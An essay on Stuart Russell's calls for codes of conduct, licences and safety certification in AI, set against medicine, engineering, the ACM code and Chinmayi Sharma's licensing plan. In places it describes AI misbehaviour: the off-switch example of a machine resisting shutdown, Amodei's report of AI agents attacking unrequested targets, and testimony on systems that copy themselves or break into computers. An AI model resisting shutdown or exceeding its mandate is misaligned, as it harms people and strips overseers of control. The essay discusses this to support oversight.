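# Stuart Russell's call for binding professional standards in AI

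## What has Stuart Russell asked of AI researchers and engineers?

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, with Peter Norvig, and he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group that works on keeping AI systems under human control. *Stuart Russell*, a short biography from Cambridge's Bennett School, lists him as a Fellow of the Royal Society and a member of the US National Academy of Engineering.

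Since at least 2018, Russell has argued that safety is part of doing AI competently, as it is in civil engineering and medicine. He has also asked governments for licences and compulsory safety tests. A country could adopt a binding code of conduct for researchers without requiring safety tests for products, or the reverse. These requests are easy to confuse because the same words ("standards", "licensing", "certification") appear in all of them.

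### Rules on people, companies and products

Medicine is a clear example of a profession with binding standards. Doctors must complete approved training and pass examinations, and they work under a written code. A medical board hears complaints against them, and the law allows only licence holders to perform certain acts, such as surgery. This legal restriction makes the other rules enforceable. Without it, a professional society could expel a member for misconduct, which might embarrass him, but he could keep doing the same job.

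An occupation can have some of these features without the others, and regulators can also set rules for the firm or its product instead of for individual workers. Five kinds of rule matter for what follows.

| Kind of rule | Whom or what it binds | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Members of an occupation | A written set of duties that members should follow, with or without penalties |
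| Licence to practise | A person | Legal permission to do certain work; the work is illegal without it, and an authority can withdraw it |
| Certification | A person or product, by choice | A credential showing that the holder met a standard; work without it stays legal |
| Developer licence | A company | Permission to build or release certain AI systems |
| Product approval | A system, whoever built it | The system must pass set tests before anyone may sell or use it |

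Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. An aircraft's "airworthiness certificate" is product approval in the table's terms, since the aircraft may not fly without it. "Licensing" can mean a permit for a company or for an engineer. For each of Russell's statements, it therefore helps to ask who would be penalized for breaking the rule and what they would lose.

### The bridge that falls down

In *Stuart J. Russell*, a chapter of his interview collection *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford asked Russell whether an arms race with countries such as China was a serious worry. Russell thought it plausible that a party in such a race would neglect control. Part of his answer was that the field should change what it counts as good work. He said that AI people cannot control "is just not good AI", just as nobody would call a bridge good if it collapsed. Civil engineers do not advertise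 that their bridges stay up, he said, because that is part of what "bridge" means.

Laid out in steps, the argument seems to be this:

1. People make some things for a purpose, and a thing that defeats its purpose is a bad thing of its kind.
2. The purpose of AI is to help people achieve their objectives.
3. A system that people cannot switch off or correct may defeat their objectives.
4. So a system of that sort is bad AI, and whoever builds it has done the job badly.

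Russell's argument depends almost entirely on the claim about purpose, and he knew that his field did not define AI that way. On the usual definition, which he gave Ford at the start of the interview, an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve *its own* objectives. A machine that skillfully pursued a badly chosen goal, and disabled its off switch to do so, would be excellent AI by that definition. Russell called the definition a mistake. He wanted machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives, and which remain uncertain what those objectives are. His comparison with bridges is therefore partly a proposal, because civil engineers never needed persuading that a bridge should stand, while Russell is asking AI researchers to accept a meaning of AI that their own textbooks did not contain.

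Russell's definition includes uncertainty because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them interrupt it. A machine whose only objective is to fetch the coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to its owner and 0.4 to it being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops it exactly when the action would do harm, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Leaving the off switch alone therefore raises the expected value by 4. If the machine's confidence that the action is good rises to 0.9, the gain falls to 1. If it is certain, the gain is zero and it has no reason to permit interruption.

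Russell calls this incentive the margin of safety. He calls an AI system "provably beneficial" if people are provably better off with it than without it, and he told Ford that the proof held "at least in a simplified mathematical framework". For example, the calculation above assumes that the owner never misjudges, though most real owners sometimes do.

If the whole field did accept Russell's meaning, the result would be a norm. Engineers would have a reason to think less of a colleague who shipped an uncontrollable system, and examiners would have a reason to fail a student who designed one. But that alone would not justify a law. A novel that bores every reader is bad, but no one needs a permit to write one. States regulate bridge design because a collapse kills strangers who could not have checked the drawings beforehand. An argument for making bad AI illegal needs similar premises about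 who suffers and whether they can protect themselves, and the meaning of the word "bridge" does not provide them.

In 2018 Russell relied partly on the market to discourage harmful products. People would not buy a personal assistant that might book them into a $20,000-a-night hotel room, and a domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would destroy its industry. Both failures harm the customer, who can stop paying. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described the recommender systems that choose what each social media user sees. Companies train them to maximise clicks or engagement, and he cited theoretical analysis and simulations suggesting that they do so by making users more predictable. Unlike the customers in his 2018 examples, social media users keep using the product despite the harm.

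In the 2018 interview, Russell also warned that a major control failure would kill the field of AI, as he thought Chernobyl and Fukushima had killed nuclear power. But a developer would share that damage with all its rivals while keeping the rewards of being first for itself. This is a reason for a rule that binds everyone at once, and a better argument for enforcement than anything in the bridge comparison.

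### Codes of conduct, 2019 to 2021

In chapter 10 of his book *Human Compatible* (2019, pp. 251–253), Russell wrote that no implementable recommendations on controlling AI yet existed. Once provably safe methods exist, he wants software design templates, "professional codes of conduct" built around them, and matching university curricula. He does not propose licensing individuals in this passage.

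A code that told engineers to build controllable systems before anyone knew how would either forbid the work outright or require only good intentions. Civil engineers can obey a rule against building bridges that collapse because they have methods for calculating loads, and colleagues can check the calculations. Russell seems to have put the method before the code in 2019 for the same reason.

Russell soon stopped making a code of conduct wait for a proof of safety. In an October 2021 interview with The Guardian, *Yeah, we're spooked*, he said that AI researchers had spent most of the field's history in the laboratory, mostly failing to get things to work, so the question of real-world impact hardly arose. Now the systems worked, and "we have to grow up very quickly to catch up." The newspaper reports that he called for a code of conduct for researchers, legislation and treaties to ensure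 the safety of systems in use, and training to help researchers avoid problems such as racial bias. Not waiting for a proof is reasonable if the code is to cover matters like bias, where researchers can already do better or worse work. The report mentions no penalty for breaking the code.

In late 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of broadcast talks. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021), he was the first computer scientist chosen to give them. In the lectures he compared the AI developer with a good doctor and proposed codes of conduct as an answer to the rush to be first.

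The doctor is in one respect a better comparison than the bridge, because "good doctor" is already a judgement on a person. Medicine also has formal oversight beyond a shared idea of what a good doctor is. Rob Reich, a political philosopher, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that AI has nothing like medicine's ethical apparatus. Every hospital has an ethics committee, biomedical researchers must go through a review board, and someone who invents a drug in a garage cannot test it on people until the US Food and Drug Administration approves a trial. Reich said that someone with an AI model can train, deploy and share it as they please.

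A researcher who refuses to cut corners may lose the race to be first to one who cuts them. A shared code could help by holding both to the same rule, but only if there is a penalty for breaking it. Russell later told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that pretty much all the leading chief executives admit an enormous risk to humanity, and that in private they say they wish they could stop. If he reports them correctly, they already believe the risk is enormous and carry on anyway, so a written duty without a penalty would probably change little for them.

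### Licences for companies and tests for products, 2023 to 2026

In his Senate testimony of July 2023, which is the fullest list of his requests, Russell said that effective regulation first requires "licensing of providers" and the registration of regulated objects, meaning hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. Throughout the testimony, a provider is whoever puts the system on the market. The provider must show that the system is safe and must pay any fine. The licence would apply to the developer, so an engineer employed by a licensed company would not need her own.

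Russell thought the regulatory burden could be light. He pointed out that restaurants in the United States need about ten kinds of permit to open, plus government-mandated training for every employee, yet some 50,000 new ones open each year. The training requirement is the only rule in that passage that applies to individual people. He used it to show how much regulation an ordinary trade can bear, and did not ask for an equivalent in AI.

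Russell called for product approval as well as the licence. In nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches alike, he said, the provider must demonstrate that a product meets safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

Russell could not say what the criteria for the gravest risks should be, and he conceded that nobody knew how to write a rule prohibiting only the systems that threaten human existence. Standard nuclear plants have an accepted safe design that a law can require, but AI had none. He said existing methods of improving a model's behaviour after its main training were so porous that, if they were reactors, they would leak continuously and explode frequently. He instead proposed minimum requirements. A system should not copy itself, break into other computers, defame real people or give guidance on making biological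 weapons. The authorities should immediately take any system that did these things off the market, and providers should have to build in a working means of shutting down a system and all its copies. Russell called these conditions necessary but insufficient, because a system could meet all of them and still do harm.

Four years after *Human Compatible*, the condition it had set for templates and codes was, by Russell's own account, still unmet. His plan for what would follow once it was met had also changed somewhat. In 2019 the plan was for provably safe methods to lead to professional codes. In 2023 he told the Senate that once such forms of AI exist, they "can then be mandated", which suggests a law about products. He referred to the people who build the systems only in general terms, saying that until then only regulation and "a pervasive culture of safety" can prevent serious harm.

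Russell was also unenthusiastic about licensing bodies. Near the end of the testimony, he said he preferred to address the problem of bad actors with a technical check built into computer hardware, partly because this would avoid the need for "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities".

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell's *When Code Isn't Law* (2024) helps explain the focus on products and firms. It argues that regulators cannot directly analyse, specify or audit a system made by deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data), because its behaviour emerges from the training and no one designed it. In the bridge comparison, an engineer's signature on the drawings means something because a second engineer can check them. A trained network has no equivalent drawings to inspect, so even a conscientious engineer cannot vouch for it in the same way.

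The three do not dismiss the older model of regulation, an expert agency like those that oversee aviation and nuclear power. They want policymakers to contain the risks of today's opaque systems while supporting research into provably safe ones. They write in their abstract that effective governance will likely require consolidated authority, "licensing regimes", mandatory disclosures about training data and modelling, formal verification of how systems behave, and a capacity for rapid intervention. The abstract does not specify who would hold the licences, but companies seem more likely, given the rest of the list and Russell's testimony a year earlier.

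By 2026 Russell usually compared AI to aircraft. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview published in January, Handelsblatt asked him what rules should bind companies on the way to superintelligence. He answered that they must prove that the system is safe and benefits people. He added that "safe" is hard to define exactly for AI, but fairly simple to define for an aeroplane.

The comparison did its main service in September 2026, in an exchange with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei was no opponent of regulation. In June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported, he had called for mandatory testing for several kinds of risk, among them biological weapons and loss of control. In September he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate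 at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that no one had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps:

- independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each leading company, a step to which he committed Anthropic at once;
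- common safety standards, and limits on the pace of progress, among companies in democratic countries;
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

Russell replied in the Guardian. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the reply, he objected to Amodei's central image of a Formula 1 safety car, which slows every driver without ending the race. Russell said safety requirements cannot depend on how much time a slowdown provides. A new aircraft, he said, enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it as airworthy, even if that takes more than a year. He asked readers to imagine Boeing releasing a new aeroplane every year in the hope that there would be time to finish testing it.

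Russell acknowledged common ground with Amodei, who also wants models above a given level of capability to hold certificates showing that they meet set safety criteria. Russell considered this much the same as the "red lines" approach, which requires developers to prove a system safe before anyone uses it. The two differ over what should happen when the tests are unfinished. Amodei wants companies to take "adequate time" for safety work, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have, and he says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. Russell would delay the release until the tests are finished, however long that takes.

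He also said that the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system should be about one in 100 million a year. By his account, some heads of AI companies estimate the danger at one in ten or one in five. If they mean the risk per year, their figures are ten or twenty million times higher than his. If they mean the risk over a decade, their yearly figures are still roughly one or two million times higher. It is not at all clear how anyone would show that a system meets Russell's standard. Aviation authorities can use measured failure rates for parts and a very long record of flights, but there is no comparable record for a kind of machine that no one has built yet. In practice, the standard might prohibit such systems for some time. Russell appears to accept that, as InternetUA reports him as saying that humanity is entitled to stop the technology if it becomes unacceptably dangerous,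 whatever investors have already spent.

Russell compares AI with fields that regulate both people and products. Aviation authorities approve aircraft and license the pilots who fly them and the mechanics who sign off repairs. Nuclear plant operators also need licences, and bridge designers commonly do. Since 2023, Russell has mostly applied the product side of this comparison to AI. He has asked for a code of conduct for individual researchers and engineers, and the training to go with it. He does not ask that they hold a licence to practise in the 2018 interview or the Senate testimony, and InternetUA reports no such request in his reply to Amodei.

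The barrister Jacob Turner surveyed the many ethical codes proposed for designers of AI and concluded that putting any of them into effect would take practical steps, which might include a uniform professional system of regulation and training. Russell's "professional codes of conduct" would need something similar to be binding, since a code by itself gives nobody the power to stop an engineer from working.

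## How binding are the codes that AI and computing already have?

In medicine and American civil engineering, an authority can stop someone from practicing. Computing has had written codes for about half a century, but the societies that publish them can exclude people only from their own activities.

### How doctors and civil engineers lose a licence

If a nurse in the United States reports that a surgeon operated while drunk, the complaint goes to the state medical board, whose staff first check that the board has authority over the case. Investigators collect the hospital's records, interview witnesses and usually ask another doctor to judge the care. If the danger looks immediate, the board can suspend the surgeon's licence before any hearing. Otherwise it files formal charges, which he can answer with a lawyer and witnesses. The board may reprimand him, restrict his practice, or suspend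 or revoke his licence, and he can appeal to a court.

Once the board has revoked his licence, operating on anyone would be a crime. The board also reports the revocation to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals must check before letting a doctor practise there, so moving to another state is unlikely to help him. The patient can sue for malpractice whatever the board decides.

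Medicine's standards have not prevented all negligence, as Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, acknowledges in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). But they give a medical board something definite to judge a doctor's conduct against.

An American civil engineer takes responsibility for a design by signing the final drawings and stamping them with her seal, which carries her name and licence number. To get the licence, she normally needs an accredited degree, two examinations and about four years of experience. Building authorities will generally not accept plans for a public structure without a seal. She may seal only work that she did herself or closely directed, so stamping a stranger's drawings for a fee is misconduct even if the design is sound.

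The Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City is the standard example of what happens when a sealed design fails. Two suspended walkways collapsed there in 1981, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. After a change during construction, the lower walkway hung from the upper one instead, which roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Nobody at the engineering firm caught the error. Missouri revoked the licences of the engineer whose seal was on the drawings and the project engineer who worked under him.

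In Britain, though, people can do most civil engineering without a licence, and membership of the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) is closer to certification. Russell's comparison with bridges therefore supports a licence to practise only if he has the American kind of system in mind. ICE does have a code of conduct, and in April ICE (2026) announced that it had overhauled the code, partly because of the rise of AI.

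### The industrial exemption

Even in the United States, most engineers have no licence. Most states have an "industrial exemption", which lets engineers employed by a manufacturer work on its products without one. For example, an engineer who designs a car's brakes usually doesn't need a licence. The manufacturer is responsible for the car, which must meet federal safety standards.

AI companies look much more like carmakers than like bridge designers. Their engineers are employees who work in large teams on a product sold to millions of people, whereas a bridge is a single structure on a particular site. If a state declared AI development to be a branch of engineering, a typical licensing exemption would probably still cover nearly everyone at a leading AI company. To license them, the legislature would also have to narrow the exemption.

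This weakens the bridge comparison as an argument for licensing individuals. Russell's later comparison with aircraft avoids the problem, because an aircraft maker's engineers generally work without licences while the government certifies the design. The manufacturer's exemption is easier to defend where the law regulates the product in some other way. American AI companies need no certificate like an aircraft's before they release a model, so their engineers have the exemption without the product approval that helps justify it in aviation.

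### The ACM Code of Ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing researchers and professionals, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018, the first revision since 1992. The revision was meant to put computer workers on a par with doctors, lawyers and others who have ethical codes, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018).

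The code is part of the *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* and has 25 principles: seven general ones, such as avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy, nine on professional work, seven on leadership and two on compliance. Several come close to what Russell wants. Professionals should work only in areas where they are competent, evaluate systems thoroughly, "including analysis of possible risks", and take special care of systems that become part of society's infrastructure. The guidance on evaluation singles out machine learning and advises against deploying a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict, unless its makers keep reassessing them.

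A developer who took that guidance seriously might have to hold back many current models, but few developers are obliged to follow it. The preamble addresses all computing professionals, including students and anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way", yet it requires a commitment only from members of ACM and its special interest groups and from people who accept their awards. ACM had nearly 100,000 members at the time of the revision, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. Developers don't need to join ACM to write software, and membership soon lapses if a member stops paying dues.

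ACM's enforcement procedures, as they stood in 2022, began with a written complaint, normally filed within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics decided whether to pursue it. If so, ACM staff or committee members interviewed those involved and reviewed documents, and the chair then decided, in consultation with the chief executive, whether the member had broken the code. A member who rejected the proposed penalty could get a hearing before ACM's governing Council, or sometimes before a panel of three Council members. The Council had to find the violation more likely than not, and three-quarters of all its members had to vote for any penalty. ACM now sends appeals to a separate committee, whose decision is final.

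On paper this is similar to a medical board, but ACM may decline any complaint at its discretion, including one that is already the subject of a lawsuit or a government investigation. A serious AI accident would very likely lead to both. ACM's penalties are also much lighter. The mildest is a letter of admonishment, followed by bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM, and the heaviest is expulsion.

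ACM receives few complaints under its code. Its disclosure committee reported in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, that ACM had received five to ten a year since 2018, and that two to five of these were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM has nearly 100,000 members, so this is at most about one complaint per 10,000 members a year. Over the same period, ACM received about 100 complaints a year under its separate rules for publications. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* counted 82 new claims under those rules in fiscal 2025, 62 of them about authorship and plagiarism.

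ACM used its heaviest penalty in June 2021, when its Council voted unanimously to revoke the membership of Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, Li had corrupted the peer review of papers at several conferences. He gave a student the names and scores of the reviewers of the student's paper, and had him draft favourable comments for the reviewers to post. After the student raised concerns that the results were wrong or falsified, Li pressed him to publish. ACM also banned Li from publishing in its journals and proceedings until 2036.

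That is a severe punishment for an academic computer scientist, whose career depends on publishing, but an engineer who builds models at a company and never submits a paper would hardly notice it. Li's offence was also against the research community. ACM keeps most of its cases confidential, so it is difficult to find out whether it has ever punished a member for building a dangerous system. In 2023 the disclosure committee proposed sharing more and allowing ACM to inform the offender's employer in serious cases. A law firm that reviewed the draft warned of a significant risk of defamation claims. Medical boards commonly publish their disciplinary orders under statutory authority.

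### IEEE, AAAI, NeurIPS and IASEAI

Three other codes cover many of the people who build AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) requires its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", a phrase common in engineering codes. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, adapted its code from ACM's. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a code of ethics for submitted papers.

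| Code | Whom it binds | Who judges | What an offender can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Members and award recipients | The ethics committee's chair, then a panel or the Council | Membership; access to ACM's events and publications |
| IEEE | Members | IEEE's own committees and board | Membership |
| AAAI | Members | AAAI itself | Membership; access to AAAI's activities |
| NeurIPS | Authors who submit papers | Ethics reviewers advise; the programme chairs decide | Acceptance of the paper |

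One advantage of the NeurIPS code over the others is that the judges see the work before publication and do not have to wait for a complaint. But a company can release a model without submitting a paper about it to any conference, and the code then does not apply to the release.

None of these bodies can take away a person's right to work. Mittelstadt made this point about IEEE and ACM in 2019, and Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann repeated it in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The same is true of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Russell leads. Nobody needs to belong to it to work in AI, so a member who broke any code it set could lose their membership and some of their reputation, but not their job.

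### Does reading a code change what developers do?

A code without serious penalties might still do some good if it made people think. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer, then responded to eleven short cases by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure". Most of the cases came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, and the rest came from an earlier study of business students.

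The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group, of 29 students and 49 professionals, read that the ACM code was central to the company's culture, saw a short version of it and had a link to the full text. The control group, of 34 students and 56 professionals, read only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. Neither the students' nor the professionals' answers differed significantly between the two groups in any of the eleven cases.

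One case resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code (43%) chose to write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 without it (38%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The result is weaker evidence against codes than it may look. The groups were so small that if the code had cut the share of professionals who chose to cheat from 40% to 20%, the study would have missed the change about four times in ten, and more often after the researchers corrected for running eleven tests. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. Finally, participants only said what they would do, and each case gave them just two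 options.

More importantly for Russell's proposal, nobody in the experiment stood to lose anything by ignoring the code. The study tested the effect of reading a code, so it cannot show what would happen if breaking one could end a career. Research on other occupations is more informative. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt reports a meta-analysis, a pooled study of earlier results, in which merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes helped only where organisations had made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

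McNamara and colleagues also found a pattern they had not set out to test. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so knowing about the scandal may not explain their answers. Still, it is suggestive that knowing about a real case and its consequences was associated with better decisions when a list of principles was not.

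### What medicine has and AI lacks

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on a set much like the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued against expecting these principles to work as well in AI as in medicine, because AI development lacks medicine's common aims, professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and accountability. A binding code could supply some of these much more easily than others.

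Accountability is the easiest, since a code under which people can lose their licence is a form of it. But somebody has to be accountable, and Mittelstadt points out that large teams build AI systems, that often no single person fully understands them, and that a fault can rarely be traced to one individual. In civil engineering, one engineer seals the work on behalf of a large team, which is fair because she can check it. Nobody can check a neural network that way, but an engineer who sealed one could still answer for whether the team had carried out the required tests and reported the results honestly.

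Common aims are harder to establish. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer works for a company whose main duties are to its shareholders, and the people her system affects may never have dealt with the company. A code could not make these interests agree, but it could settle which comes first. If her manager told her to skip a safety test, she could reply that she might lose the right to work if she obeyed. The manager would gain little by replacing her, because the replacement would be under the same rule. Mittelstadt writes that today an employee who puts the public before the company often faces serious personal consequences.

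A profession cannot acquire a history just by writing a code. Medicine's standards became specific partly through its disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi doctors' experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses of human subjects in the United States. The American Medical Association has been revising its code since 1847. But a disciplinary body that published its decisions would gradually build a record of what counts as bad practice in AI, and engineers could learn from the cases. ACM keeps its cases confidential, which may protect the accused but prevents most of this learning.

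A code can do least about a lack of methods. Almost everyone agrees that AI should be "fair", but people mean incompatible things by it, and Mittelstadt complains that developers have to work out for themselves what such principles require. Safety is similar. Until provably safe methods exist, a code can require developers to document their models and submit to outside audits, as Mittelstadt recommends, but it cannot specify how to build a system that is certain to behave well.

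Mittelstadt leaves open the possibility of AI becoming a profession. He calls it a "regulatory oddity" that states license the people who provide public services but not those who build systems to assist or replace them. Because AI developers vary so much, he suggests that licensing could start with those who build high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He does not expect this soon, because earlier proposals to license computing professionals had seen little uptake, and ACM itself had opposed licensing software engineers. He also warns that professional ethics can direct blame at individuals when the fault lies in the company's business model, and wants any new standards to apply to both AI companies and their employees.

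## Who argues for licensing AI engineers, and how would it work?

Chinmayi Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, has worked out the most detailed plan for licensing AI engineers as American states license doctors. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, which the Washington University Law Review published in 2025, she argues that harmful AI comes largely from engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. She opens with the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of tools for diagnosing patients and predicting the spread of the virus, some within four weeks, and hospitals used them on patients. A review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use. Sharma writes that the basic errors behind such tools would be malpractice in a licensed profession.

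### Sharma's licence

Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not, because Sharma thinks they offer the public no service, much as a physician studying a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. This exemption fits poorly with her pandemic example, because researchers built many of those tools and would have needed no licence until somebody put one on the market.

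A federal board would decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model would. She prefers a board to a fixed legal definition because the boundary will probably move, as it did in medicine when nurse practitioners gained licences for work that only physicians used to do. The board would include members of the public and equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers. Applicants would have to complete standardised training and then show competence. Sharma also wants AI degrees to cover safety, security and ethics, which few now require.

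The board and professional associations would write the standards, which would have to be far more specific than existing codes. Her model is the handbook that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, reviewing research, testing draft criteria in the field and inviting public criticism. She calls the ACM code "threadbare" by comparison. Standards would also differ by use, since a training method that suits medical diagnosis may not suit national security.

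If an engineer broke the standards, colleagues or members of the public could complain to the board, whose tribunal could fine her, order more training, or suspend or revoke her licence. People harmed by the system could also sue her for malpractice, even if they had never dealt with her or her employer.

For large teams, Sharma borrows a rule applied after the Hyatt walkway collapse. The American Society of Civil Engineers held the engineer whose seal approved the final design responsible for all of it, including parts others had handled. Likewise, whoever gave final approval to an AI product would be responsible for everything from the choice of data to the attempts to make the system misbehave before release.

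Malpractice law would protect careful engineers too. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may find a practice careless even if everyone in the trade follows it, whereas a court hearing a malpractice case defers to the profession's customs, as expert witnesses describe them. An engineer who followed a respectable minority view would therefore normally not be liable. According to Sharma, courts will not treat AI engineers this way until the profession has a licensing system with mandatory standards.

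### Why she expects engineers to gain power over companies

Under this system, an engineer could refuse an unsafe instruction by citing the standards. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if the doctor would have to treat them negligently. Sharma writes that Meta, similarly, could not make its engineers open-source highly capable models if the profession prohibited it. She also expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would give managers a financial reason not to ask for dangerous work.

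In an interview with Fordham, she suggested that engineers could refuse, as a profession, to build facial recognition for the police. That would give a licensing board a great deal of power. Many people would want an elected legislature to decide what equipment the police may have, and including a few lay members on the board only partly addresses that objection.

Sharma expects two further gains. Professional duties would override some corporate secrecy, so engineers at rival companies could warn one another about dangers, as airlines and aircraft makers already do. Engineers would also own their licences and could take them to a new company and show them to investors, whereas licensing companies or models would keep talent at the largest firms. The second gain seems doubtful for the most advanced systems, because a licence would not cover the cost of training one. Sharma herself cites estimates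 that training a system cost about $4 million and could cost up to $500 million within ten years.

### The objections she answers

Bryan Choi, another law professor, had proposed treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases, but he doubted that the idea suited AI engineers, whose field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to organise the field. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and trained surgeons who dropped an instrument would pick it up and carry on operating. Licences, longer courses and entrance examinations helped to change that. She adds that doctors still prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work.

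The point about drugs supports her argument less than it seems to. A doctor can prescribe a drug that nobody fully understands because trials have shown that it helps patients and a regulator has approved it. AI engineers in the United States have no such approval to rely on, so a licence alone would leave them in a worse position than doctors.

The objection Sharma takes most seriously is that professions use licences to keep out competitors. She concedes that some licensing rules are hard to defend. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. To prevent AI licensing from being used to exclude competitors, she relies on the board's mixed membership and on the Federal Trade Commission, which can bring antitrust cases against licensing boards.

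She also concedes that state medical boards lack staff and money and tolerate poor care as a result. She proposes a well-funded federal board with an open disciplinary process, perhaps with a separate agency to enforce the standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accounting. These safeguards don't address whether anyone could set up such a board, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, doubted that the idea was feasible.

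### The engineer who can be replaced

Sharma's plan depends on engineers being able to refuse. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) explains why they often cannot. Suppose developers find that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and that fixing this would make the tool perform worse. They can tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Society would be best off if every developer refused to continue, but the first to refuse may lose her job while somebody else finishes the tool.

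The evidence on how often this happens is thin. Strümke and colleagues generalise from developers who approached them at conferences. *Living with AI and emerging technologies*, a paper from BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT (the British Computer Society), gives figures from a 2023 survey of 1,304 members, 19% of whom had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year. When asked how their employers had helped, 41% of those who answered said they had received no support. Of that group, 13% reported threats of dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their roles. That is about 13 people if only members who had faced a challenge answered.

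A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates the problem of replacement. A company asks two developers, A and B, to build a harmful feature. If both refuse, the company drops it and each gets 0. If only one accepts, that developer gets 2 and the other gets −14, because she loses her job and the harm happens anyway. If both accept, each gets −1, because they keep their jobs but have to live with the result.

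| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −14, B: 2 |
| A accepts | A: 2, B: −14 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by accepting. She gets 2 instead of 0 if B refuses, and −1 instead of −14 if B accepts. B faces the same payoffs, so both accept and get −1, although each would get 0 if both refused. A code that only tells them to refuse doesn't change these payoffs.

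Now suppose that anyone who accepts faces a penalty of 20, such as the loss of a licence, with probability *q*. The average penalty for accepting is then 20*q*.

- If B refuses, A gets 2 − 20*q* by accepting and 0 by refusing. Refusing is better when *q* is above 0.1.
- If B accepts, A gets −1 − 20*q* by accepting and −14 by refusing. Refusing is better only when *q* is above 0.65.

When *q* is above 0.1, joint refusal is stable because neither developer gains by accepting alone. But joint acceptance is also stable until *q* reaches 0.65, so between those values each developer's best choice depends on what she expects the other to do. At *q* = 0.3, for example, A should refuse only if she thinks B is at least 64% likely to refuse too.

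The code's effect also depends on how often a board enforces it. Punishing one offender in twenty would leave the original dilemma in place, while punishing one in five would make it possible for both developers to refuse, though they might still both accept if they were nervous. ACM receives few complaints a year, so its rate is presumably well below either of these.

Protecting the person who refuses would also help. If the loss from refusing alone were 3 instead of 14, refusing would be the best choice whatever the other developer did once *q* passed 0.1. This is a good reason to combine a licence with legal protection for whistleblowers, which BCS also recommends.

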